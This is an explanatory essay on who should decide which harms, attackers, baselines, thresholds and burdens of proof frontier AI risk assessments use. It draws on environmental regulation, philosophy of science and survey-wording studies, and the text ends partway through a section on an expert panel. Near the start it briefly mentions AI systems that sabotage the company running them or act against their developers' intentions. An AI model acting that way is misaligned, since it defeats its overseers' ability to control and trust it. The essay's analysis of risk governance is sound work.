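# Who should decide which questions a frontier AI risk assessment asks

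## What a frontier AI risk assessment is and which choices define it

A frontier AI risk assessment is an organised judgement about how likely an advanced AI model is to cause severe harm, or to help someone cause it, and how bad that harm would be. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time. Most of the harms assessed have no close precedent. They include a pandemic that someone starts on purpose with a model's help, a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, and an AI system that sabotages the company running it. Developers, the companies that build the models, carry out most of these assessments.

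In every assessment, someone has to decide which harms count, who the imagined attacker is, what to compare the model with and what result would be alarming. Question setting means making these decisions before anyone gathers evidence. Environmental risk assessment, a much older field, has a formal stage for this called problem formulation. In AI, the decisions are spread across several documents, and developers write most of those documents.

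### From safety framework to release decision

The first of these documents is the safety framework, a developer's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does about the results. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the earliest one in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework that describes their thresholds. Signatories to the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached. In the passages METR quotes from both texts, the developer still sets the thresholds.

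Anthropic's documents show how a framework leads to a decision about one risk, that people with little training could obtain known biological and chemical weapons. The current framework is version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The chief executive and a designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, propose changes to it. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees that helps choose the board.

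The company's specialists then work out a threat model, which describes who or what could cause the harm, how, and with what resources. In Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026), the attackers are individuals or small groups with modest means who attempt mass murder, and the concern is that a model could raise novices to the level of experts. Anthropic consulted Deloitte and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio on this threat model. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier developers, describes two ways to build a threat model. Analysts can start from a catastrophe and ask how AI might enable it, or start from something a model can do and ask where misuse might lead.

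The developer uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of ability at which it says it will add safeguards or stop. For this risk, Anthropic's threshold is the ability to significantly help people with roughly an undergraduate science degree make or obtain such weapons and use them. A model that crosses the threshold can still be released if its safeguards are good enough, and many frameworks have a separate standard for judging that.

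The developer runs dangerous-capability evaluations to find out whether a model has reached the threshold. These tests check whether the model can do, or help a person do, something that could cause severe harm. Outside firms often help. For example, SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science worked with Anthropic on its longer virology tasks. The results appear first in a system card, a document the developer publishes with each new model.

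In a risk report, the developer goes further and argues, with evidence, how much risk its models pose once the safeguards are in place. Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Its own experts draft the text, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. In February they rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible".

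Outside review comes last and is the least settled step. Anthropic requires it only when a report covers a model past the company's threshold for automated AI research and the public version omits important information, or when the Trust asks for it. Reviewers comment on whether the report contains enough information, how good its reasoning is, where they disagree and what would reduce the risk. That list does not include the choice of threat models, though reviewers may publish any criticism that does not disclose confidential material. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic did not adequately support its own conclusion on that subject.

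The developer also decides whether to release a model, and can release it before all of these documents are published. Customers were already using Claude Opus 4.6, the main subject of the February report, when the report came out. The decision doesn't always depend on a capability score. Johnson (2026) reported in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that Anthropic held back a new model for six weeks in November 2026 because its filters against misuse were not yet good enough.

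### Seven choices made before testing

Seven choices shape an assessment before the first test: the harms considered, the attacker and route assumed, the tasks used to represent the threat, the point of comparison, the threshold and its time period, the burden of proof, and the systems covered.

Companies share a vocabulary, but their lists of harms differ. OpenAI tracks biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack and AI self-improvement. Anthropic's four thresholds cover known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned AI (systems that act against their developers' intentions) in high-stakes settings, and automated research. None covers cyberattack, although fear of hacking was part of the reason for the November delay. Google DeepMind includes harmful manipulation, and Cohere, a developer that sells mainly to businesses, includes illegal discrimination. Anthropic says it chose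 its harms based on expected damage, a clear role for AI, historical plausibility, and a few other considerations, such as how little warning a threat would give. It set aside radiological and nuclear weapons on that basis, because difficulty getting materials holds back their makers more than lack of knowledge does.

The choice of attacker matters just as much, since a model that greatly improves a novice's chances may not help a specialist. For new biological weapons, Anthropic assumes a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The attacker's route to the model also matters. An attacker might use prompts to get around a public chatbot's safeguards, or steal the model's weights (the numerical values that make it work) and run it without safeguards.

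Task definition covers the tasks, participants, tools, comparison and success criterion of one test. Responsible testers don't ask people to build a weapon, so they use harmless tasks instead. A participant might draft a plan, answer questions about laboratory images or carry out a safe procedure that requires similar skills. Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to tell from strong results on such tasks how much AI would help someone working on an attack over months, partly because experts disagree about how much hands-on skill matters.

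The baseline is what a model is compared with, and uplift is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the baseline. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world without generative AI. Anthropic includes the best AI models of 2023 in the baseline for its new weapons threshold. Microsoft uses whatever is available now, including models that anyone can download, and Meta also counts other companies' frontier models.

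These dates reflect a disagreement about marginal risk, the risk one model adds to what already exists, as opposed to total risk. A fixed baseline measures every model against the same point, but it can hold a careful company to a standard that its rivals ignore. A moving baseline avoids that problem but allows what the Frontier Model Forum calls "risk creep", in which each new model adds only a little risk to the one before, every developer passes its own test, and the total keeps rising. Anthropic's February report rated both marginal and total risk for known chemical and biological weapons and reached the same rating on each, so the distinction didn't matter there. It can matter a great deal when several companies already sell similar models.

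A risk threshold has to specify how much harm counts and over what period. Britain's National Risk Register treats an event with more than 1,000 deaths as catastrophic. Anthropic's threshold for new biological weapons is roughly 10,000 times higher, at consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19, which killed 7 to 13 million people by one estimate that the company cites. A test may last two days or two months, and Anthropic's threshold for automated research depends partly on how much AI progress happens in a year. Assessments also go out of date. Anthropic's second risk report appeared on 14 August 2026 and covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The Frontier Model Forum leaves open how much risk is acceptable and calls for public discussion of the question.

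Evidence about dangerous abilities is often unclear, so somebody must also decide who bears the burden of proof. A developer could add safeguards only once tests show danger, or add them unless tests show safety. OpenAI faced this choice in August 2026 with Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's highest cybersecurity threshold, "Critical", includes the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help. Nobody had shown that Astra could do this, but *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) records that OpenAI could not rule it out on preliminary results, so it paused internal work that fell short of stricter security controls. If OpenAI had required proof of danger, the same results might not have led it to pause that work.

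The last choice is which systems to cover. A system card covers one model. The February report covered Anthropic's activities as a whole, including models that only employees use. Under the July framework, a report must cover every public model, but an internal model only if it poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than earlier reports described. An internal model whose only new risk was biological would fall outside that rule. Axios (2026) reported in *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* that Anthropic's August report covered an internal model, "Model 2", which the company had no plans to release. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) instead covered the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

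### One set of results, opposite conclusions

An invented example shows how much two of these choices can affect an assessment's result. Suppose a developer recruits 300 people with some scientific training, splits them into three equal groups, and gives them all a harmless laboratory-planning task that stands in for a step in making a weapon. The success rate is 12% in the group with the AI model, 8% in the group with web search, and 2% in the group with neither. Under its framework, the developer will add safeguards if the model at least doubles people's success rate.

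Compared with web search, uplift is 12 divided by 8, or 1.5 times, and the model has not crossed the threshold. Compared with no tools, it is 12 divided by 2, or 6 times, and the model is far past the threshold. Both calculations are correct and use the same task, but they address different questions. The first is how much the model adds for someone who already has the internet, and the second is how much it adds for someone who has no tools.

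The margin of error is wide because only twelve, eight and two people succeeded in the three groups of 100, so a few lucky guesses would change the ratios a lot. The 95% range, calculated in the standard way on the logarithm of the ratio, is roughly 0.6 to 3.5 times against web search and 1.4 to 26 times against no tools. Both ranges include 2, so the outcome depends on what the developer must show.

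| Rule for adding safeguards | Compared with web search | Compared with no tools |
|---|---|---|
| The best estimate is 2 times or more | No safeguards | Safeguards |
| The data show that uplift is above 2 times | No safeguards | No safeguards |
| The data fail to show that uplift is below 2 times | Safeguards | Safeguards |

If the trial had 1,000 people in each group and the same percentages, the ranges would narrow to about 1.1 to 1.96 times and 3.8 to 9.5 times. Neither would include 2 any longer, so all three rules would give the same answer for a given baseline. The two baselines would still give opposite answers, and adding more participants would not change that.

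Real trials have the same structure. In one that Anthropic ran, people using Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people with only the internet. That was below the threshold of 2.8, but Anthropic applied its stronger safeguards because it was not comfortable ruling out the need for them.

### Who could set the questions

Developers make most of these choices today, in the frameworks and reports they write. Governments could make them through legislation, regulators or state testing bodies. Independent evaluators such as METR, which test models or review a developer's case but don't build frontier models, could set the questions as well as check the answers. A mixed panel, with members from industry, government, research or the public, could set them jointly. Ordinary citizens could also take part directly through participatory technology assessment, in which they meet for organised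 deliberation, help assess a technology and advise decision-makers. The seven choices need not all go to the same group. One body could choose the harms and the acceptable level of risk while another designs the tasks.

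## Whether setting the question is a scientific or a political act

Specialists in biology, computer security and machine learning know far more than most people about how an AI model could cause harm. It seems natural to let them decide what a risk assessment should ask. The main argument against doing so has four steps:

1. Every assessment has to select the harms it covers, the baseline it uses and the errors it will tolerate.
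2. Evidence alone cannot settle those selections.
3. A selection that spreads risk between people needs some authority from those people.
4. So expertise alone does not entitle anyone to make it.

The debate predates frontier AI. Philosophers have disputed since the 1950s whether evidence alone is enough to accept a scientific hypothesis, and regulators of chemicals, crops and nuclear waste have had to act while that dispute remained unresolved.

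### The farm-scale trials and the choice of baseline

Hardly anyone denies that assessors have to choose which questions to ask. People disagree more about how much that choice matters, and a British experiment on genetically modified (GM) crops measured this unusually clearly.

Between 2000 and 2002, researchers working for the UK government ran the farm-scale evaluations. They tested genetically modified (GM) crops that could survive a weedkiller strong enough to kill almost every other plant in a field. Weeds and their seeds feed insects and birds, so the researchers wanted to know how such crops would affect farmland wildlife. They used around 60 fields for each crop, planting half of every field with the GM variety and half with an ordinary one. Farmers managed the ordinary half as usual.

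The results for the spring-sown crops appeared in October 2003. GM beet and oilseed rape did badly, with fewer weeds, weed seeds and butterflies in their halves of the fields than in the ordinary halves. GM maize did well, with more weeds than the ordinary maize beside it, because farmers had sprayed the ordinary half of about three-quarters of the maize fields with atrazine. This herbicide is especially hard on weeds when farmers apply it before the weeds emerge. The same month, European Union member states agreed to withdraw atrazine.

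The trial had therefore compared GM maize with a kind of farming that was about to end. Perry, Firbank and colleagues reanalysed the data in *Nature* in 2004 and forecast how many weeds would grow under the herbicides likely to replace atrazine and its chemical relatives. In their forecast, the advantage of GM maize shrank but did not disappear. The forecast relied on little data, since only four of the sites they analysed had used none of these chemicals. The government gave the maize conditional approval in March 2004 and wanted further study of the replacement herbicides. Bayer, which owned the variety, gave up on it within weeks, saying the conditions made it uneconomic.

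Once everyone agreed that the aim was to predict future farming, a fact about European law showed that atrazine was the wrong comparison, and existing data gave a better one. But the evidence did not set that aim. The researchers compared GM crops with conventional farming and left out organic farming, and they counted wildlife and ignored farm incomes. Someone who cared most about organic farming or farm incomes, as some people did in Britain's public debate on GM crops, would have wanted a different trial without being wrong about any fact.

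Setting a baseline for AI risk also involves both a factual question about whether attackers already use other companies' models and a value judgment about whether a developer should answer only for the risk it adds.

### Whether scientists can just report the probabilities

Setting a tolerable error rate is harder to classify, because scientists do it every day and treat it as technical work. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that it is partly an ethical choice. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. We'd want to be much surer that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. The usual 5% significance level, which Rudner noted is a convention, means accepting a one in twenty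 chance of announcing an effect where there is none.

Rudner set aside the simpler argument that scientists make a value judgement when they pick a problem to study, so the philosophical dispute that followed is mainly about error. Opponents' usual reply to the simpler argument was that picking a problem comes before science begins, so science itself stays free of values. That may be an adequate defence of objectivity, but risk assessment raises the question of who should choose which harms to study. If that choice falls outside science, being a good scientist doesn't qualify anyone to make it.

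Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should report how probable each hypothesis is, rather than accept or reject it, and leave the decision to the people who will act on it. Suppose tests make it highly probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no live virus. That might be good enough for a vet who wants to inoculate pet monkeys but not for a doctor who wants to inoculate children, so a scientist who declares the batch safe or unsafe can't serve both.

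Let p be the probability that the hypothesis is true, G the gain from acting on it if it is true, and L the loss from acting on it if it is false. Acting is worthwhile when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L. In an example of Jeffrey's, a skater thinks it four times as likely that the ice will hold as that it won't, so p is 0.8. Skating is then worthwhile only if a soaking is less than four times as bad as an afternoon's skating is good. The scientist supplies p, and the skater supplies G and L.

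For AI, this would divide the work neatly. A developer's specialists might report a 10% chance that a model gives novices serious help with a biological weapon, and a board or a government would decide whether 10% is too much. Under this arrangement, when OpenAI could not rule out that Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold, its testers would have estimated the chance that it had, and someone else would have decided whether that chance justified pausing work.

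Rudner had anticipated the objection. He argued that a scientist who reports that the probability is p has accepted the hypothesis that it is p, and so has already judged how much evidence is enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept that hypothesis either, but he counted Rudner's argument among the most serious difficulties for the proposal. Another was that the proposal needs a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines probabilities.

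Douglas (2000) gave a more practical answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. Scientists make many smaller choices that could be wrong before they have any result to report, and the people who use the result usually never hear about them. Douglas's examples come from research on dioxin, a toxic pollutant. In 1978, toxicologists at Dow Chemical published a study in which they gave groups of 50 female rats different daily doses for two years and then looked for liver tumours. Pathologists have read the slides three times, and for the middle dose they counted 20 rats with tumours in 1978, 27 in 1980 and 9 in 1990.

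The paper industry had asked for the 1990 reading, which raises the concern about sponsorship bias familiar from medical research. But that reading also used newer diagnostic categories, so the sponsor may not explain the drop. Even with those categories, the seven pathologists disagreed and settled the matter by majority vote. All three readings found significantly more tumours at this dose than in undosed rats, so the dispute was about the size of the danger.

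A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers, but calling them all tumours will make dioxin look worse than it is and may lead to costly, unnecessary regulation. Normally, pathologists aren't told which rats received which dose, so any bias affects all the groups alike. That couldn't fully work here because the higher doses had visibly damaged the livers.

The choice of model had larger consequences. The lowest dose of dioxin produced no significant increase in tumours in the rats. Some toxicologists took this as a sign that small amounts are safe. Others pointed out that a 1% increase in cancer cannot be detected in a group of 50 rats but would affect a great many people in a population of millions. Douglas reports that countries that assumed a safe level allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as countries that did not.

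A defender of Jeffrey could respond that the scientists should publish the three tumour counts, both models, and the result for each combination. That would help, and AI developers could do more of it. But in general nobody can publish every possible combination, so somebody has to pick which ones to show. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, concedes that critics were right to fault Rudner's reasoning but argues that, for practical reasons, scientists who advise policymakers can't avoid value judgements. In risk assessment, Brian MacGillivray has defended the value-free ideal. Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019), in *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, replied that his criticisms defeat some versions of the argument against it but leave trade-offs that no formal method can resolve.

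Douglas gives values this role only where there is real uncertainty and an error would foreseeably do harm outside the laboratory. She adds that wanting a result to be true is never a reason to believe it. With those limits, the claim that evidence alone cannot settle the selections is sound.

### From the Red Book to problem formulation

In 1983, the US National Research Council published *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government*, usually called the Red Book. Critics suspected agencies of bending their science to fit decisions they had already made. The Red Book told agencies to keep a clear distinction between risk assessment, which estimates the harm, and risk management, which decides what to do about it. It divided assessment into four steps: identify the hazard, work out how the response changes with the dose, estimate people's exposure, and describe the overall risk. It did not include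 a step for deciding what to assess.

The committee knew that assessors make choices science can't settle. It listed dozens of points where they must choose between plausible assumptions, and it advised agencies to publish guidelines for these choices in advance. Its argument for separating risk assessment from the approval decision is still good, because nobody can trust an estimate of a product's danger if the people who want to approve the product can also adjust the estimate. AI developers are not required to separate the two.

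Under this scheme, an assessment can be technically excellent and still miss what worries the people at risk. *Understanding Risk* (1996), a report by a later National Research Council committee, addressed this weakness. It recommended that officials, scientists and the "interested and affected parties" formulate the problem together, and that they alternate between analysis and discussion as evidence comes in. The committee's reasons were partly democratic and partly practical. Local people may know things about their exposure that specialists don't, and they are unlikely to trust an assessment if they had no part in choosing its questions.

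The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set out a procedure in its *Guidelines for Ecological Risk Assessment* (1998). The officials who will make the decision first meet the scientists, and outside parties where appropriate, to agree on goals and scope. In the next step, problem formulation, the scientists turn those goals into something they can measure. For example, "a healthy river" might become the survival and reproduction of its salmon. The scientists also draw a conceptual model of how a pollutant could reach the salmon and harm them, similar to an AI threat model, and write a plan for the analysis.

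*Science and Decisions* (2009), also from the National Research Council, recommended a similar opening stage for risk assessment generally. It advised agencies to begin with the options for dealing with a problem, so that the assessment would help them choose between those options. It also recommended involving outside parties throughout, with time limits so that consultation could not delay a decision indefinitely.

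All four documents leave the measuring to specialists, but who takes part before the measuring starts has changed since 1983. The documents are only recommendations and guidance, however, and a committee's support for wider participation doesn't prove that such participation produces better questions.

### Yucca Mountain

Scientists, a regulator and a legislature all had a claim to the same choice in a dispute over nuclear waste. In 1987 Congress made Yucca Mountain, in the Nevada desert, the only candidate site for burying the country's most radioactive waste. In 1992 it told the EPA to write a safety standard for the site "based upon and consistent with" the advice of the National Academy of Sciences.

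In *Technical Bases for Yucca Mountain Standards* (1995), a National Research Council committee found no scientific basis for ending the assessment at 10,000 years, the period covered by the EPA's general rules for nuclear waste. It thought scientists could assess most of the physical and geological behaviour of the Yucca Mountain site for about a million years, and that the greatest risk might come tens or hundreds of thousands of years from now. It recommended judging the site at the time of peak risk, whenever that was. But it would not say how much risk was acceptable, writing that it had "no particular authority or expertise" to judge that question, which belonged to society.

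The Department of Energy had projected that releases from the Yucca Mountain nuclear waste site would peak after about 400,000 years, according to Gitlin (2008), in *EPA's Final Health and Safety Standard for Yucca Mountain*, a briefing for Congress. The EPA's 2001 rule nevertheless limited doses only for the first 10,000 years. During that time, a hypothetical person living about 18 kilometres south of the site, with local food and water, could receive no more than 15 millirem of radiation a year from the waste. The department had to calculate and publish the doses for later periods, but no limit applied to them.

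The EPA gave five reasons. It already used 10,000 years for other long-lived hazardous waste and in its general nuclear waste rules, and many other countries used the same period. Regulating up to the peak would be unprecedented, while a shorter period would focus attention on things people can control, such as the repository's design. And nobody could say much about how people would live that far ahead, and so how much radiation they would receive. These are partly policy reasons, and the Academy's committee had acknowledged that it had not addressed the policy aspects of choosing a period.

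Nevada and several environmental groups sued. In *Nuclear Energy Institute, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004), the D.C. Circuit struck down the 10,000-year period on narrow grounds. Congress had required the EPA to set a standard consistent with the Academy's advice, and the agency had adopted a limit the Academy had expressly rejected. The judges wrote that this "might be a very different case" if the agency had started from peak risk and then adjusted for policy concerns. The EPA could write a new rule or ask Congress to let it depart from the advice. In High Country News' *Court says Yucca Mountain design unsafe*, a nuclear industry representative said the court had never called 10,000 years wrong or unsafe, which is a fair reading. The judges also let the EPA keep its hypothetical person 18 kilometres away, because evidence on the cost of pumping water supported that choice.

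Both sides of the argument can cite this case. The scientists' preferred period prevailed over the regulator's, but only because an elected legislature had given the scientists' advice legal force. The EPA remained free to decide what risk was acceptable, a question on which the scientists claimed no authority.

EPA's *Public Health and Environmental Radiation Protection Standards for Yucca Mountain, Nevada* (2008) kept the 15-millirem limit for the first 10,000 years and added a limit of 100 millirem a year from then until one million years out. Critics objected that this gave later generations less protection. The EPA estimated the yearly risk at the later limit as 5.75 in 100,000. Critics cited the same risk multiplied over a 70-year lifetime, which is about 4 in 1,000.

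Gitlin reports that the Department of Energy later estimated the highest average dose at 2 millirem a year. If that estimate is right, the site would meet either limit, so the dispute over the period changed what the government had to prove but not whether the site would comply.

### Where the authority could come from

Most of the people whom Yucca Mountain might harm have not been born, so nobody can ask for their consent. If choices about spreading risk need authority from the people at risk, that authority has to come through their representatives. But representation can let a national majority place the risk on one state, as happened in 2002 when Congress overrode Nevada's formal objection to the site.

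Companies might also object that they routinely impose risks on people without asking them. A carmaker decides how strong to make a door, and the public accepts this because safety and liability laws limit the decision. An AI developer could claim the same kind of indirect authority. California's Senate Bill 53 leaves the thresholds to developers, which could mean that the legislature delegated the choice or that it had not made up its mind. Either way, California's voters cannot speak for people in other countries, who would also be exposed to a pandemic started with a model's help.

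These objections don't refute the conclusion that expertise alone is not enough, but that conclusion is modest. Authority alone isn't enough either. The EPA had legal power over the Yucca Mountain standard and chose a period for which the Academy could find no scientific basis. An expert body with a legislative mandate would satisfy the argument. A company that assessed its own models might too, if a law specified which harms to cover and how much risk to accept.

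## How the wording of a question changes the answer in AI surveys

Experts can only answer the questions they are asked. Surveys of AI researchers show how much the choice of question matters, because a survey team can ask similar people about the same subject in different ways and measure how the answers differ. This is much harder to do with a company's risk report.

People who argue about these surveys often mix up three effects. A framing effect is a change in answers caused by rewording a question without changing its subject. When a definition changes, people are estimating a different event and may be right to answer differently. The choice of topic comes before both and determines what the survey is about.

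### How random assignment isolates a framing effect

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the best-known example in 1981. They asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Of the students who read this version, 72% chose the certain programme. Another group read that 400 people would die under the certain programme, which is the same outcome, and only 22% chose it.

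This comparison works only if the two groups are alike. Giving each person a version at random spreads optimists, pessimists and specialists about evenly across the groups. Any difference in answers too large to be luck must then come from the versions.

*Framing effects in inflation expectation surveys* (2026) describes a change the Reserve Bank of New Zealand made to its household survey in 2022. The bank stopped offering a set of ranges for future inflation and let people write in their own number. To test the effect, researchers randomly gave 800 people one format or the other. Those who wrote their own number expected inflation to be 2.90 percentage points higher. Anyone who compared the bank's surveys from before and after the switch could have mistaken the effect of the new format for a change in what households expected.

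However, many changes to a question's format have very little effect on the answers. DellaVigna, Otis and Vivalt (2020), in *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, asked people to predict the results of three economics studies and randomly varied four features of the questions. Forecasts differed little whether people typed a number or moved a slider, whichever units they used, and whether the reference values were large or small. Only a wider slider consistently produced higher forecasts. A critic who suspects a framing effect therefore still has to test for it.

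### Years and probabilities

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran large surveys of AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of the 2022 survey, which had 738 respondents, and the 2023 survey, which had 2,778. All respondents had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. About one in six people contacted took part.

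The team used two kinds of question to find out when respondents expected AI to reach various milestones. In the fixed-probabilities version, respondents gave the number of years until a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. In the fixed-years version, they gave the probability that it would be feasible within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. Both sets of answers are points on the same curve, which shows the probability rising over time. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance within 20 years should therefore give that pair of numbers in either version.

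Half the respondents got each version and kept it throughout the survey. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves.

One milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. In 2023, the fixed-probabilities group put a 50% chance of this 17 years away, while the fixed-years group put it 34 years away. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), which reported the 2016 survey, had found the same kind of effect in all its prediction questions. The effect is not limited to AI researchers. According to AI Impacts' *Chance date bias*, workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, also gave later dates in the fixed-years version.

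Nobody has established the cause. Part of it may be statistical, because the two versions collect different points on the curve, and a curve fitted to three points can be inaccurate between them. The years in the question may also have the same effect as the wide slider, leading respondents to think that 50 years is a reasonable time to wait.

No one knows which version is more accurate, so AI Impacts chose to give them equal weight, which is a sensible compromise but not the only option. Its published forecast from 2023 was a 50% chance by 2047. With only one version, the team could have published a date near 2040 or near 2057, depending on which it used. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025), a survey of researchers and the public about whether AI could have experiences, used the same two versions.

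These dates are no longer much use as forecasts. In an earlier version of the 2023 results, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) reported that respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing mathematical problems such as the Millennium Prize problems. AI has since solved a problem of that kind, more than twenty years sooner than they expected. This doesn't affect the comparison between wordings, because both groups answered in the same few weeks and knew equally little about future progress in AI.

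### All tasks or all occupations

The AI Impacts surveys contain a much larger gap. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Others estimated when this would be true of every occupation, which the survey called "full automation of labor". Both groups were asked to consider what would be feasible and ignore whether anyone would adopt it.

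| Survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

In all three surveys, the date given for machines being able to do all occupations was later than the date for all tasks. If an occupation is a collection of tasks, it should be no later, because a machine that can do every task can do every occupation. The gap also appears in the earlier, less likely dates, where a planner might look for a warning. In 2023, respondents gave a 10% chance by 2027 for all tasks and by 2037 for all occupations.

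Grace and colleagues don't know why estimates for tasks and occupations differed. They call the gap a framing effect only "insofar as" the two questions refer to the same event, and the questions differed in more than one word. Only the people estimating tasks had to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people estimating occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named a job that they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a surgeon may make full automation seem more remote. The 2024 version of the paper adds that people may have associated occupations with physical work, or estimated when employers would use the machines, despite the instruction not to.

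Comparing groups can therefore show that the two sets of questions produce different answers, but not which feature of the questions is responsible. To find out, the team would have to change one feature at a time, for example by asking about all occupations without the four examples.

The 69-year gap probably combines a framing effect with a change of definition, in proportions that nobody has measured. A job arguably involves more than its tasks, such as dealing with the unexpected and knowing what to do next. If so, the two questions define different events, and different answers are reasonable. But on a broad reading those abilities are tasks too, and the survey specified "every task", so it is hard to believe that they account for the whole gap.

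### Four ways to ask about extinction

Wording had a smaller effect on answers about extinction. In 2023, Grace and colleagues gave each respondent one of three versions of the question. The general version asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power for humanity. Another limited this to the next 100 years. The third asked for the probability that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcomes.

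In the general version, 47% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%. The figure was 41% with the time limit and 51% for loss of control. The time limit makes the event narrower, so a lower figure makes sense. The higher figure for loss of control is odd, because losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause extinction, and extinction by that route can't be more likely than extinction from AI by any route. Naming a vivid cause can make an outcome seem more likely, but the gap between 47% and 51% is small enough to be chance. With groups of 1,321 and 661 people, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −1 to 9 percentage points.

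All respondents also divided 100% between five possible long-run results of high-level machine intelligence, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", and 38% gave at least 10% to the extremely bad result. They had to assume that such machines would exist, which should raise the estimated danger if it has any effect. The figure was still the lowest of the four, perhaps because people had to leave some of the 100% for the good results.

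Depending on the question's wording, 38% or 51% of the AI researchers surveyed saw at least a 10% chance of disaster. The median answer was 5% or 10% in every version, so the survey's finding on this subject doesn't depend much on wording.

In another wording test, the team asked how much society should prioritise AI safety research and gave half the respondents an extra example, about bias in AI systems. Their answers did not differ from the other half's, and the team combined the groups.

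### Percentages or odds

The most dramatic result comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how to make predictions more accurate. In 2022 it ran a tournament in which subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting contests, estimated the risk of human extinction by 2100. It also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts.

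The institute then surveyed people from the same sample again, using a different form. It showed them about ten events with known probabilities, including death by lightning (1 in 300,000 over a lifetime) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X" for each risk. The median estimate for extinction from any cause fell by a factor of 750,000, to 1 in 15 million, and the median for extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000, to 1 in 30 million.

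Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, discussed the test with Rodriguez and Harris (2024) in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He suggested that people who give a low number often don't know the difference between 2% and 1 in 300,000. When the institute later removed the least likely examples from the list, several people chose the lowest number left. They may have been trying to say "very unlikely" with the numbers available.

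The test does not show that odds alone produce lower answers than percentages, because the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time. It also questioned the same people twice instead of randomly assigning them to one form. The examples may have caused most of the difference. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that readers generally find "1 in 20" more alarming than "5%". Someone who feels this way would choose a smaller number to express mild concern in odds. This could lower the answers, but hardly by as much as the institute found.

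It is also unclear whether giving people examples improves their answers. Examples might bias people towards tiny numbers or help them understand what such numbers mean. Karger leans towards the second view and tested it on Rodriguez, who first put the chance of dying from a bee or wasp sting below 1 in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her estimate to 1 in 70,000, closer to the true figure of around 1 in 50,000. This is only one anecdote, and it concerns a risk with good statistics, which don't exist for extinction.

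At the time of the interview, the institute had not repeated the test with experts or superforecasters. Grace and colleagues think AI researchers may be less susceptible because they know the subject and work with numbers. They also found that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes, which would be surprising if the high numbers came from inexperience with rare events. But an effect a thousand times weaker would still change an estimate of 3% to about 1 in 20,000, and governments might treat the two risks very differently.

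### When a share of votes became a probability

In November 2025 the same institute published *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the first results from a regular survey of 339 experts. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots could load a dishwasher with occasional help. In the rapid scenario, AI would write prize-worthy novels and do years of research in days or weeks.

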